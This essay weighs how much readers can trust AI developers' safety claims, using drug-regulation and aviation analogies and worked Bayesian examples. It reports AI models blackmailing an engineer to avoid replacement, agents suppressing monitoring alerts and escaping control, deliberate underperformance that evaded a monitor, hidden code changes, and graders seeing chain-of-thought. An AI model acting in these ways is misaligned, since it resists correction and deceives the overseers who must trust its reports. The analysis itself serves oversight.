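Readers learn more from borderline results on tests that would be expensive to fail. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the safety level Anthropic gave the model but thought the company's way of deciding safety levels was "breaking down" and might not give the right answer for Opus 5. If a developer's staff explain away one in five of the problems testers find, a clean result loses as much value as it would from a 20% chance of a late change.

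### What deadlines did to drug approvals

Nobody has measured how much deadlines reduce the accuracy of AI safety tests, but researchers have studied their effect on drug regulators. Since 1992, the FDA has collected fees from drug makers under agreements that commit it to decide most applications within a fixed time. In 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported that drugs approved just before these deadlines were more likely to have serious safety problems later, meaning that the company withdrew the drug or had to add a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind, to its label.

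The original figures were 14% for drugs approved near a deadline and 3% for the rest. The FDA pointed out errors in the data and said its own records showed no statistically significant difference. Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings but said the FDA had missed "a whole bunch" as well, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. His corrected figures were 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline and 5% of 226 others. When he added data through 2007, the rates rose to 20% and 9.7%, according to Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds*.

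The finding held after these revisions, but the ratio between the two groups fell from nearly five to three and then to two. The corrected percentages also correspond to only about 13 drugs with problems in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of the 13 had been errors, the rates would have been 10% and 5%, a difference that chance could explain. Two later publications also questioned how robust the result was, but Clark Nardinelli, an FDA economist, co-wrote both, so these critics had a stake too.

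In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020; journal version 2021) studied deadlines that no law imposes. Regulators in the United States, the EU, Japan, China and South Korea gave 18.6% of their drug approvals in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in December later had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs, and those approved at month-ends had a similar excess. The December estimate was only borderline statistically significant for the United States but clearer for Europe.

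Cohen and colleagues tested several other explanations. December drugs were no more novel than others, which suggests that regulators had not saved their hardest cases for that month. Companies do not seem to have timed risky applications to get a hurried review, because drugs whose applications were due for a decision in December had no more adverse effects than the rest. Before Thanksgiving, the excess appeared in the United States but not in Europe. It was also larger in years when regulators had left more of their approvals until December. The American results held after the researchers allowed for market size, which affects the number of reports because more people take popular drugs.

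They also suggest why hurried regulators approved more drugs rather than rejecting more. An approval immediately counts as visible output, while its harms may take years to appear. A rejection annoys companies and patients at once. An AI developer has similar reasons to prefer release, and it also earns money from the product.

Both studies are correlational, and both concern regulators, not companies testing their own products. The regulators already had years of trial data when they decided, so a deadline could only make them read it less carefully, whereas an AI tester with a deadline collects less data. The drug studies therefore support the view that deadlines make approvals less reliable, but their percentages cannot be applied to AI.

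### Automation, earlier testing and delayed releases

OpenAI's reply about automation has become stronger since 2025. Before releasing GPT-5.6, it used more than 700,000 hours of chip time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and it described the testing as more intensive than for any earlier release. For Astra, it estimated 200,000 hours for one measured part of the effort and said its newer methods made better use of the same computing power. The Astra searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI then addressed them, so this kind of search does find real problems.

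Automation raises the daily rate at which testers find hazards. If it tripled the 5% rate, one week of testing would be equivalent to three weeks at the original rate, and a clean result would leave a 3.7% chance of a hazard. But automation works best when a program can tell whether an attempt succeeded, as when an attack either breaks into a computer or does not. To learn whether a novice could follow a model's laboratory instructions, testers need volunteers, a laboratory and usually more than a week. OpenAI treated Astra as High risk in biology as a precaution and noted that laboratory studies might later change that conclusion.

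Developers can also say, with some truth, that they test throughout training and not only in the last few days. METR received a first version of GPT-5 four weeks before its release, and OpenAI's testers had early versions of GPT-4o for more than two months before launch. But early testing is better at revealing a hazard than at ruling one out. A dangerous ability in an early version will probably still be there in the final one, but if an early version fails at a task, a later, more capable version may still succeed.

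OpenAI delayed Astra's release because of its cyber capability, according to The Next Web (2026). The delay is evidence that OpenAI's staff would not explain away a clear failure. It is weaker evidence that testers had enough time, because even after the delay AISI found that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis.

### Adjusting the ratio for the testing window

The starting ratio of about 2 for a developer's claim that a capability is absent assumed that tests would miss 20% to 40% of dangerous capabilities. At a rate of 5% a day, testers would need 18 to 32 days of search to do that well. When the window is known, the reader can replace the assumption with a figure for that window:

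*false-claim rate = 1 − (chance the hazard was in the tested version × chance testers would find it in the time × chance the developer would report it)*

The table assumes that the tested and released versions are the same. It also assumes that the developer misreports 31% of the hazards its tests find, as in the older antidepressant trials, and publishes 97% of true claims. The number of days should include all time spent seriously searching for the hazard, inside and outside the company.

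| Days of search | Chance that tests miss the hazard | Likelihood ratio | Reader who began at 80% ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 1.1 | 81% |
| 7 | 70% | 1.2 | 83% |
| 14 | 50% | 1.5 | 86% |
| 30 | 22% | 2.1 | 89% |
| 60 | 5% | 2.8 | 92% |

If there is a 20% chance that the hazard was introduced after the tests, the ratio for 30 days falls from 2.1 to 1.7. If instead the result was borderline and the launch was close, the reader might raise the misreporting rate from 31% to 50%, which lowers the 30-day ratio from 2.1 to about 1.6. For a clean result from outside testers who were free to publish a bad one, the reader can leave out the misreporting rate, which restores the ratios of 1.4 for a week and 20 for 60 days.

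The reader still has to choose the daily rate. One way is to estimate how long these testers would need for an even chance of finding the hazard, taking into account how long they took last time. A rate of 5% a day implies two weeks, so a reader who thinks one week is enough should count each day double. AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, so if the same team found nothing in a week of testing similar safeguards, that would be much stronger evidence than the table suggests. If a week of questions and answers found no sign of a biological capability that only a laboratory study could reveal, that would be weaker evidence.

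When nobody discloses the window, the reader should assume a week, which is typical of the windows developers and testers have stated since late 2025, and use a ratio of about 1.2. The developer always knows how long the window was, so it cannot claim that it had nothing to report, as it could for a test that may never have taken place. Under this rule, a developer that gave testers three days would gain only the difference between 81% and 83% by staying silent. If the system card shows that the developer ran the same tests on a series of earlier versions, a ratio of 1.5 is reasonable.

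Readers who do not have to decide at once can wait for more testing. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators hold drugs approved in a December rush and look at them again in January. A bank could similarly start a new model on low-risk work and reconsider the safety claim two months after release. If outsiders kept searching as hard as the original testers and found nothing, the 10% doubt would by then be well below 1%. This works only for hazards that outsiders can look for, so waiting would do almost nothing to reduce the doubt about a model that only the developer's staff can use.

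## Whether blanket scepticism makes developers disclose less

All the discounts so far are based on the assumption that a developer would publish the same things however readers reacted, which may be wrong. If readers distrust a candid developer as much as an evasive one, or punish it for the problems it admits, developers no longer gain from being candid, and readers may end up with less information than before. Developers benefit from this argument because it gives critics a reason to go easier on them, but some outside researchers and journalists share the worry.

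### What a developer gains by admitting a problem

Suppose a developer finds in testing that its model sometimes deceives users, and nobody outside knows. It can admit this in the system card, publish a general assurance that the model is honest, or leave the subject out. Admitting it would cost $25 million in lost customers and bad press, but readers who doubt bare assurances might then believe the developer's other claims more, which would be worth $20 million. An assurance would earn $20 million if readers believed it, less an expected $10 million for the risk of exposure. Silence would cost $15 million if readers held it against the developer, and nothing otherwise.

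| How readers react | Admit the problem | Assure without evidence | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe everything | −$25m | +$10m | $0 |
| Doubt only unsupported assurances | −$5m | −$10m | $0 |
| Doubt only silence | −$25m | +$10m | −$15m |
| Doubt both | −$5m | −$10m | −$15m |
| Doubt both, but punish admissions | −$25m | −$10m | −$15m |
| Distrust everyone equally | −$25m | −$10m | $0 |

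Admitting the problem is the developer's best choice only if readers doubt both silence and unsupported assurances, and give the developer credit for the admission. That credit has to be worth more than $15 million, or the developer would do better with an unsupported assurance.

People who say that scepticism deters disclosure often conflate three attitudes with different effects. Suspicion of silence should increase disclosure, for the reasons Grossman and Milgrom gave. Suspicion of unsupported assurances should reduce empty claims, but if nobody minds silence, a developer may delete a claim without replacing it. Hostility to admitted problems should reduce disclosure. Blanket distrust has the same effect, because developers who disclose are trusted no more than those who stay silent.

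A developer that admits a fault should still face consequences for it. Customers who leave because a model deceives people are reacting sensibly to the fault. They are punishing candour only if they move to a rival that hasn't said whether its own model deceives people.

### Companies that went quiet about the climate

Something similar has already happened with environmental claims. Campaigners and regulators accuse companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they are. Some companies have responded by saying less, which researchers call greenhushing.

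The most cited evidence comes from South Pole, a Swiss consultancy that sells carbon credits. It surveyed more than 1,400 companies in 12 countries, all with staff dedicated to sustainability. *Survey finds that most companies across nearly all sectors are going quiet* (2024) reports that 44% found it harder than before to communicate about their climate targets and blamed unclear and changing rules. According to Green Lodging News, 58% of that group, or about a quarter of the whole sample, were cutting back on this communication.

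NewClimate Institute's *Greenhushing* notes that nobody independently checked the companies' answers, and finds little evidence that greenhushing is a trend. According to Callaway Climate Insights, a separate study by Sonam Singh and colleagues also found that up to a quarter of companies play down or keep quiet about real environmental work. Neither figure shows that criticism caused companies to say less.

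Kondratjeva and Vitins (2024) come closer to testing the cause. They used regressions to compare companies before and after the EU proposed a law requiring evidence for green claims. Companies that had greenwashed more tended to tell investors less afterwards, but there was no such link for what they told consumers. Fear of the law doesn't easily explain this, because the proposal covered claims made to consumers. If the companies that went quiet had been exaggerating, readers may not have lost much.

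The timing is clearer in Canada, which in 2024 began to require companies to substantiate their environmental claims. Shortly afterwards, a group of the country's largest oil-sands companies removed every reference to its environmental initiatives from its website, according to Raymond Chabot Grant Thornton's *Greenhushing*. The group was facing legal penalties, a stronger threat than sceptical readers. It reacted as the developer in the table would if it were penalised for giving an assurance but not for staying silent.

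Criticism can also change what companies do. *The Value of NGO Activism* (Brendel, 2025) found that companies' share prices fell when campaign groups accused them of misleading environmental or social claims. Companies accused over climate claims then cut their direct emissions, but their supply-chain emissions rose at the same time, so they may have only moved some of the pollution elsewhere.

### Pilots, air traffic controllers and hospitals

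Aviation has tried to make it safer to admit mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction, and 92 people died. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The FAA set one up in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA began collecting the reports instead the following year.

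NASA removes names from the reports it receives through the Aviation Safety Reporting System before sharing what it learns. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it within 10 days normally avoids a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or pilots the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA has received more than two million reports. That total alone does not show how many pilots would have reported without the protection, and because reporting is voluntary, the reports do not measure how common a mistake is.

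In 2001 Denmark's parliament made reports of aviation incidents confidential and protected the people who filed them from punishment. Air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The same law also made reporting compulsory, which must have caused some of the increase. Still, it is hard to believe that the controllers had seen only 15 incidents worth reporting the year before, so fear had probably kept most of them quiet.

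Pilots and controllers are individuals who risk their own lives or careers. The FAA has a separate programme for companies, which spares airlines fines for violations that they report and fix. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used this programme to disclose that it had missed required fuselage inspections on 46 planes. It used the leniency to gain time, and kept flying the planes with the consent of an FAA supervisor. The FAA later proposed a fine of $10.2 million.

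Hospitals face a choice more like a developer's, because admitting a mistake may invite a lawsuit. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about errors, apologising and offering compensation when its care had been at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues compared the years before and after the programme was fully in place. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. But claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme cannot account for the whole drop.

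A later study of four Massachusetts hospitals with similar programmes used comparison hospitals to allow for such trends. Claims or legal costs grew more slowly than expected at some of the four, and none did worse. The fear that honesty would bring ruinous lawsuits therefore seems exaggerated, at least when the hospital also apologises and pays. AI developers have less reason than hospitals to be candid, because an injured patient usually knows that something went wrong, whereas users may never learn that a model failed a private test.

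### What happened after AI developers admitted problems

In May 2025 Anthropic published unflattering results from a test of Claude Opus 4. The model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and read emails saying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. The *System Card* (2025) was Anthropic's first to include a detailed assessment of misalignment, and other developers had published nothing equivalent, so readers had no similar results to compare these with.

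Much of the press coverage was accurate, though alarming. The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* explained that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and that it tended strongly to use ethical methods when it had more options. It also quoted an Anthropic researcher who wrote, "It's not just Claude". But some people on social media said the disclosures made them distrust the model and the company.

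The journalist Sharon Goldman (2025), in *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, thought the backlash to Anthropic's disclosure was likely to make other companies less forthcoming. She cited Google's late and thin report on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 without a system card as signs of a retreat. The backlash cannot explain these events, which happened in March and April 2025, before the disclosure.

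Anthropic itself kept disclosing. A month later it published results for 16 models from several developers (Fortune, 2025). Opus 4 and a Google model blackmailed the engineer in 96% of trials, and models from OpenAI and xAI did so in 80%. In May 2026 Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on this test. The improvement may be real, but newer models might also recognise the test, which had been well known for a year. A later post on Anthropic's alignment blog described four more kinds of misconduct in simulated work, including altering records and hiding a change to code.

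Anthropic may be unusual, since it markets itself partly on safety and can use such findings to support its case for regulation. But OpenAI has also published embarrassing results since then, including its monitor's failure to catch most of Astra's deliberate underperformance. These examples do not show that the 2025 backlash deterred developers, although outsiders cannot count the tests that a developer decided not to run or report.

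#### A review that worried about its own effect

Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic understanding of its own situation, and DeepMind's tests suggested that it lacked at least one of these.

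In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues checked this argument with a method from other safety-critical industries. Six people spent about a day a week on it for three months. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise little involved.

The reviewers found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said what tools the model would have. DeepMind had assumed that an AI under ordinary oversight would need exceptional stealth to do great damage, but a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024 without any stealth. The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the claim that the model did poorly on those particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. They could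 not tell whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to release the model.

In their impact statement, the reviewers worried that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing safety cases, but they offered no evidence that it had ever stopped a developer from publishing one. They tried to limit this risk by keeping their critique constructive and based on evidence. They also praised DeepMind for publishing its argument and tests, and said the gaps they found reflected the state of the field.

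The reviewers could spend three months examining DeepMind's assumptions only because DeepMind had published them. A developer that published only its conclusion would have escaped most of the criticism. A reader who counts published criticisms will therefore tend to rate the most open developers worst.

#### OpenAI's complaint about California

OpenAI's objection that California had singled it out over a problem common to all major laboratories has some merit. The suit was the first by any state over AI agents' cyberattacks, according to Reuters, although Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by its models. The state also relied on OpenAI's own reports. Attorney General Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to the Associated Press. OpenAI also told his office that it had lost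 control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). Bonta then called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" in his statement.

Another developer's lawyers might conclude it is safer to keep such a count private, or not to count at all, which would leave the public knowing less. But the state is also suing over OpenAI's earlier assurances, which it says were deceptive, so the lawyers might equally advise their client to promise less. That would mostly remove claims the client could not support.

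OpenAI's candour is in dispute. On September 16 it published a framework under which it would lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". Yet the complaint alleges that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages, according to Legal Reader's *California Files New Lawsuit Against OpenAI After Hugging Face Hack*. If so, the state had a reason to sue that had nothing to do with punishing disclosure. The suit is weeks old, so it is too early to tell whether OpenAI or its rivals will report fewer incidents.

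### Did AI companies become less open?

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 41 in December 2025.

The first edition was, in effect, a public rebuke, and more disclosure followed. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, in which they could publish new information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) says that companies disclosed something new on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounted for much of the improvement. Companies gained a point for each adequate disclosure and nothing for silence, which is close to the combination of attitudes that favours candour in the table above.

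The 17-point fall in the average score in 2025 overstates the decline. The researchers changed the indicators, making some stricter, and added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The nine companies scored in both years fell by about six points on average, from about 55 to 49. Some of them lost much more, including Meta (29 points) and Mistral (37 points), while IBM rose to 95, the highest score so far.

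Cooperation fell more sharply. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, but only 30% did in 2025. The drop could be a reaction to two years of poor marks, or it could reflect the stricter indicators, the lack of any reward, or the different list of companies. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses, whose purchasing staff may ask for this information. None of this shows that criticism caused the decline, and most of the indicators concern matters such as training data and computing power, not safety.

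Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI also declined to answer the survey for the Future of Life Institute's safety index in July 2026, and all four finished in the bottom five of nine, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A company that expects a hostile panel to mark it down whatever it says has little reason to respond, but so does a company with weak safety practices.

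### If the law requires disclosure

In reply to the deterrence argument, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that disclosure should not depend on a company's goodwill. They credit OpenAI and Anthropic with disclosing their agents' break-ins but call voluntary transparency a fragile foundation. They support the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress under which licensed outside organisations would check whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this model of oversight, so he has a stake too.

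They overstate their case when they write that the public knows about the break-ins only because the companies chose to reveal them, since Hugging Face had already reported the attack on its own systems. Their claim is stronger for Anthropic, which found its incidents by searching its records after OpenAI's announcement. One company's admission can therefore lead to another's, a benefit of candour that the payoff table leaves out.

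A legal duty to disclose penalises silence, so it should make disclosure depend less on how readers react. But it covers only what lawmakers thought to ask for, and no law required Anthropic to test whether Opus 4 would blackmail an engineer. A company that must report whatever it finds, and expects to suffer for it, can respond by investigating less. It can also avoid a reporting duty by classifying a problem as less serious, as General Motors did. OpenAI's alleged response to California's subpoenas suggests that even a direct legal demand may produce little information.

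The Danish law dealt with this by requiring people to report and protecting those who did. AI regulators could similarly reduce penalties for developers that promptly report and fix an accidental failure, while keeping full penalties for deception and hidden failures. Southwest's case suggests that developers should get the reduction only if they actually stop the dangerous activity.

### Staying sceptical without punishing candour

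Readers who track a developer's accuracy and candour separately can credit a disclosure whatever they think of its content. Anthropic's blackmail result was a reason to trust Opus 4 less with power over people's private information, but also to trust Anthropic's reports somewhat more. DeepMind deserves credit for publishing its safety case, though its tests only weakly support the broad claim in it.

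The reader should also compare the developer with its silent rivals rather than with a hypothetical company that has no problems. Suppose half of all comparable models would blackmail someone in a test like Anthropic's. One developer publishes a result showing that its model does, while a rival has never mentioned such a test. Suppose the rival would stay silent 90% of the time if its model had the fault and 60% of the time if it did not, since many companies never run the test. Its silence then raises the probability that its model has the fault from 50% to 60%. If the first developer has since retrained its model, and the reader thinks there is a 70% chance that this worked, the chance that its model still has the fault is only 30%.

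On these figures, a bank that switched to the silent rival after reading the headlines would have doubled its risk. It could instead have asked both companies whether they had run the test and what they found, and counted any refusal to answer against the company that refused. When a developer admits a problem, journalists and regulators can ask its competitors the same questions before deciding who looks worst.

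## Three real claims taken through the whole procedure

A reader with a real system card has to make all these adjustments together, on a single sentence, without letting one fact count several times. It helps to keep to a fixed order:

1. Copy out the claim in the developer's own words, and note which model it covers and what would make it false.
2. Set a prior, with a range, from evidence that does not come from the developer.
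3. Take a starting rate ("Starting rates from drug makers' reports on their own products"). For a claim that a capability is absent, assume that tests miss it 30% of the time, that the developer misreports 31% of the cases they catch, and that it publishes 97% of its true claims. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.9.
4. Adjust for the developer's record ("Adjusting for the developer's own record"), the wording ("Reading the claim itself"), costs borne ("What the developer gave up"), penalties ("What a developer would lose if its claim proved false") and haste ("Discounting tests done against a release deadline"). Each fact may change only one number.
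5. Update the odds by Bayes' rule ("How to calculate what an uncheckable claim is worth"), repeat the sum with each input at both ends of its range, and name the decision that the result supports.

### Anthropic on novel weapons

In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, 2026, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities "but not CB-2 capabilities". CB-1 means that a model can significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, while CB-2 concerns novel ones. Anthropic therefore offers no reassurance about an untrained person using the model to make a weapon from a known pathogen.

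In its card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defined a model as reaching CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit. The model would have to fill that role throughout, from designing the weapon to spreading it.

That definition is recent. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, Anthropic's framework previously referred to assisting "moderately resourced expert-backed teams", and Anthropic called the change a clarification. But the two wordings could produce different answers. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is hard to reconcile with a confident "no" under the older wording.

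On the newer question, a prior of 85% seems fair, with a range of 70% to 95%. Replacing a world-leading specialist is a demanding test, but models are improving quickly. The prior should exclude Anthropic's earlier "not CB-2" findings, because including them would count the company's word twice.

Anthropic argues that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold. Mythos 5.1 produced few original ideas, showed poor strategic judgement and tended to make mistakes that only an expert would catch. Biologists who tried to plan an attack with it rated its help at a median of 2 out of 4, and no expert gave it a 4, the score for a world-leading specialist. Of the three chemists, two compared it to a knowledgeable expert and the other gave it 0.

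One published result points the other way. In an exercise on a crop disease, general microbiologists and plant-disease specialists both wrote plans with the model's help, and graders could not reliably tell the two groups' plans apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But the specialists were not world leaders in their field, so the exercise did not test the threshold directly.

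The table applies the adjustments in order, starting from the 85% prior.

| Step | Reason | Tests miss it | Developer misreports it | Reader's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting rate | Record of drug makers | 30% | 31% | 91% |
| Record | Anthropic has assumed CB-1 when it could not be sure | 30% | 25% | 92% |
| Wording | The verdict turns on how serious staff think the weaknesses are | 30% | 35% | 91% |
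| Costs borne | Strict safeguards were in place anyway, so staff had less reason to play down a bad result | 30% | 30% | 92% |
| Penalties | California's maximum fine is too small to matter | 30% | 30% | 92% |
| Haste | Similar tests on several earlier models, counted as two weeks of search | 50% | 30% | 89% |

The safeguards in the fourth row do have a downside for Anthropic. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests, but still barred work such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic applied the same expanded safeguards to Opus 5.5.

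The result depends most on the prior, rising from 78% to 97% as the prior goes from 70% to 95%. Raising the miss rate from 30% to 70% lowers the result only from 92% to 87%, and raising the misreporting rate from 10% to 60% lowers it from 91% to 87%. The reader ends at 72% with every input at its least favourable and at 98% with every input at its most favourable. Someone who cares about the older wording, and thinks there is a 40% chance that the answer to that question is "no", ends at 50%.

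A regulator who needs 99% confidence therefore cannot rely on this claim with any of these inputs. The sensible course is to assume Opus 5.5 has the capability and examine the safeguards instead.

A review by an outside biosecurity team with access to the transcripts would change the estimate most. If the team would endorse 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones, its endorsement would raise the reader's estimate from 89% to 96%, and its refusal would lower it to 38%. METR's testing does not replace such a review. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) lists METR among the outside testers, but METR (2026) spent its 10 business days of access assessing whether the model would speed up AI research. It said it was not verifying compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it.

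### OpenAI on graders that do not see the reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In reinforcement learning, automated graders score the model's work to determine its rewards. If the graders also score the reasoning, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good and hides what it is doing.

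OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out "initial guidelines that we think should be part of such safety cases". Under those guidelines, graders "should not be able to see" the reasoning, in the words of The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. This is a recommendation about how to train models, though it is easy to misquote as "our graders do not see the reasoning". It could be excellent advice even if OpenAI had failed to follow it.

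OpenAI's policy was to keep graders from seeing its models' reasoning during training. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning in some of the training of its recent models. The share was below 3.8% of training samples in the worst-affected models, according to *Understanding the Recent AI Grading Issues at OpenAI*, a second-hand summary from Value the Markets. OpenAI argued that the accidents had not made its models' reasoning less useful for monitoring. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the reviewer for Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

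Anthropic has also had to correct a statement about its own training. It wrote in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a reasoning benchmark. In a changelog of November 24, 2025, Anthropic acknowledged that it had "incorrectly reported" this, and that the training data also included questions from the public test set. The scores it reported came from a separate set that it had not used for training. Nobody knows how many other statements about training are wrong, so two corrections are not enough to estimate an error rate. But they show that a developer's staff can be mistaken about what data their own model was trained on.

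The factual claim to test is that no grader saw the reasoning while OpenAI trained its newest model. Given the earlier accidents and OpenAI's promise of better internal processes, a prior of 50% is reasonable, with a range of 30% to 70%. The prior already accounts for the accidents, so they should not also raise the false-claim rate.

The guidelines barely change the reader's estimate. Suppose OpenAI would publish them 90% of the time if no grader had seen the reasoning and 85% of the time if one had. The figures are close because staff who did not know about a leak would have no reason to hold the guidelines back, and staff who did know might publish them as a remedy. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, which raises the reader's probability that no grader saw the reasoning from 50% to 51%. Adjusting for penalties or haste would change nothing, because recommendations are neither true nor false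 and contain no test results.

The table compares the guidelines with two kinds of evidence that would be worth more.

| Evidence | Prior of 30% | Prior of 50% | Prior of 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines only | 31% | 51% | 71% |
| OpenAI reports that it searched this model's training and found no leak | 51% | 71% | 85% |
| An outsider checks 100 random training samples and finds no leak | 95% | 98% | 99% |

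The middle row assumes that OpenAI's search would find 70% of leaks and that OpenAI would disclose 85% of those it found. The last row assumes that any leak affected 3.8% of samples, as in the worst case OpenAI is said to have found. An outsider who looked at what the grader received for 100 random samples would then have a 98% chance of catching it. If a leak affected only one sample in 1,000, the outsider would need about 3,000 samples for a 95% chance.

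If the guidelines are the only evidence, the answer depends on the prior. A random check would change it most, and one may soon be possible. Mowshowitz reported that Apollo Research is due to examine whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, and that OpenAI promised to give Apollo selected training data and records. Outsiders with inside access have found faults in OpenAI's safeguards before, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from its monitors, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

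Until someone makes such a check, a company that lets OpenAI's agents into its systems should monitor what the agents do as well as what they write. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI described a similar approach of using several layers of protection so that it does not depend on any one of them.

### OpenAI on Astra's ability to attack computers

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra "meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold", the first model it had rated so highly. The claim would be false if Astra could break into only a few well-protected systems, or needed expert help to do it. Filters that stop customers from using the ability would not make the claim false, because it concerns what the model can do.

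OpenAI had made a weaker statement in August, writing that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI based both statements on its own overlapping tests, so a reader should use only the later one.

GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, was at the High level, one step below Critical. A reader might have given the next model a 25% chance of reaching Critical, with a range of 10% to 50%. This prior should reflect the attack on Hugging Face because, although OpenAI wrote that Astra had no part in it, the attack showed what OpenAI's other agents could do.

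The claim is an admission, so the starting rate for reassurances does not apply. The starting ratio for a warning that also advertises a capability is 2.5, based on rates of 50% when the warning is true and 20% when it is false. A higher ratio is justified here because OpenAI's precautions were disruptive. In August OpenAI reported that many Astra workloads were still on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company also limited access to Astra's strongest cyber functions and warned that its safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A company that only wanted to look powerful would probably have chosen a less disruptive way, so the reader might halve the 20% to 10%, which raises the ratio to 5.

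Rushed testing doesn't change the ratio for this claim, because one success proves a capability no matter how short the test is. Penalties don't change it either, because the law punishes developers mainly for understating danger.

| Likelihood ratio | Prior of 10% | Prior of 25% | Prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (mostly an advertisement) | 22% | 45% | 71% |
| 5 | 36% | 63% | 83% |
| 10 (like an admission of lost control) | 53% | 77% | 91% |

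The prior again matters slightly more than the ratio, but the decision doesn't depend on either. Suppose a successful attack would cost a hospital 20 times as much as the faster security updates that would prevent it. The updates are worth buying if the chance of such an attack exceeds 5%. Even a 22% chance that attackers will get hold of a model like Astra is a good reason for the hospital to estimate its own chance of a successful attack now.

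Outside tests have added only a little so far, partly because AISI had limited time for some of its work before release. The evidence that would move the estimate most is an attempt by an outside team to repeat OpenAI's result on well-protected systems that the team chose. If the team would succeed 80% of the time when the rating was right and 5% when it was wrong, success would raise the reader's estimate that the rating is right from 63% to 96%, and failure would lower it to 26%.

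### Counting one weakness twice

Only three chemists rated Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5 depends on the verdict on that model. A reader might raise the miss rate for Opus 5.5 from 50% to 70%, because three people cannot test everything. That lowers confidence in the weapons claim from 89% to 87%.

When the same reader reaches the wording, they might notice that the verdict depends on a few people's opinions and raise the misreporting rate from 30% to 50%, which brings confidence below 87%. They might then decide that nobody has really tested the chemistry and lower the prior from 85% to 80%, which brings confidence down to 82%. A reader who needed 85% would now reject the claim, although the only new fact was the number of chemists.

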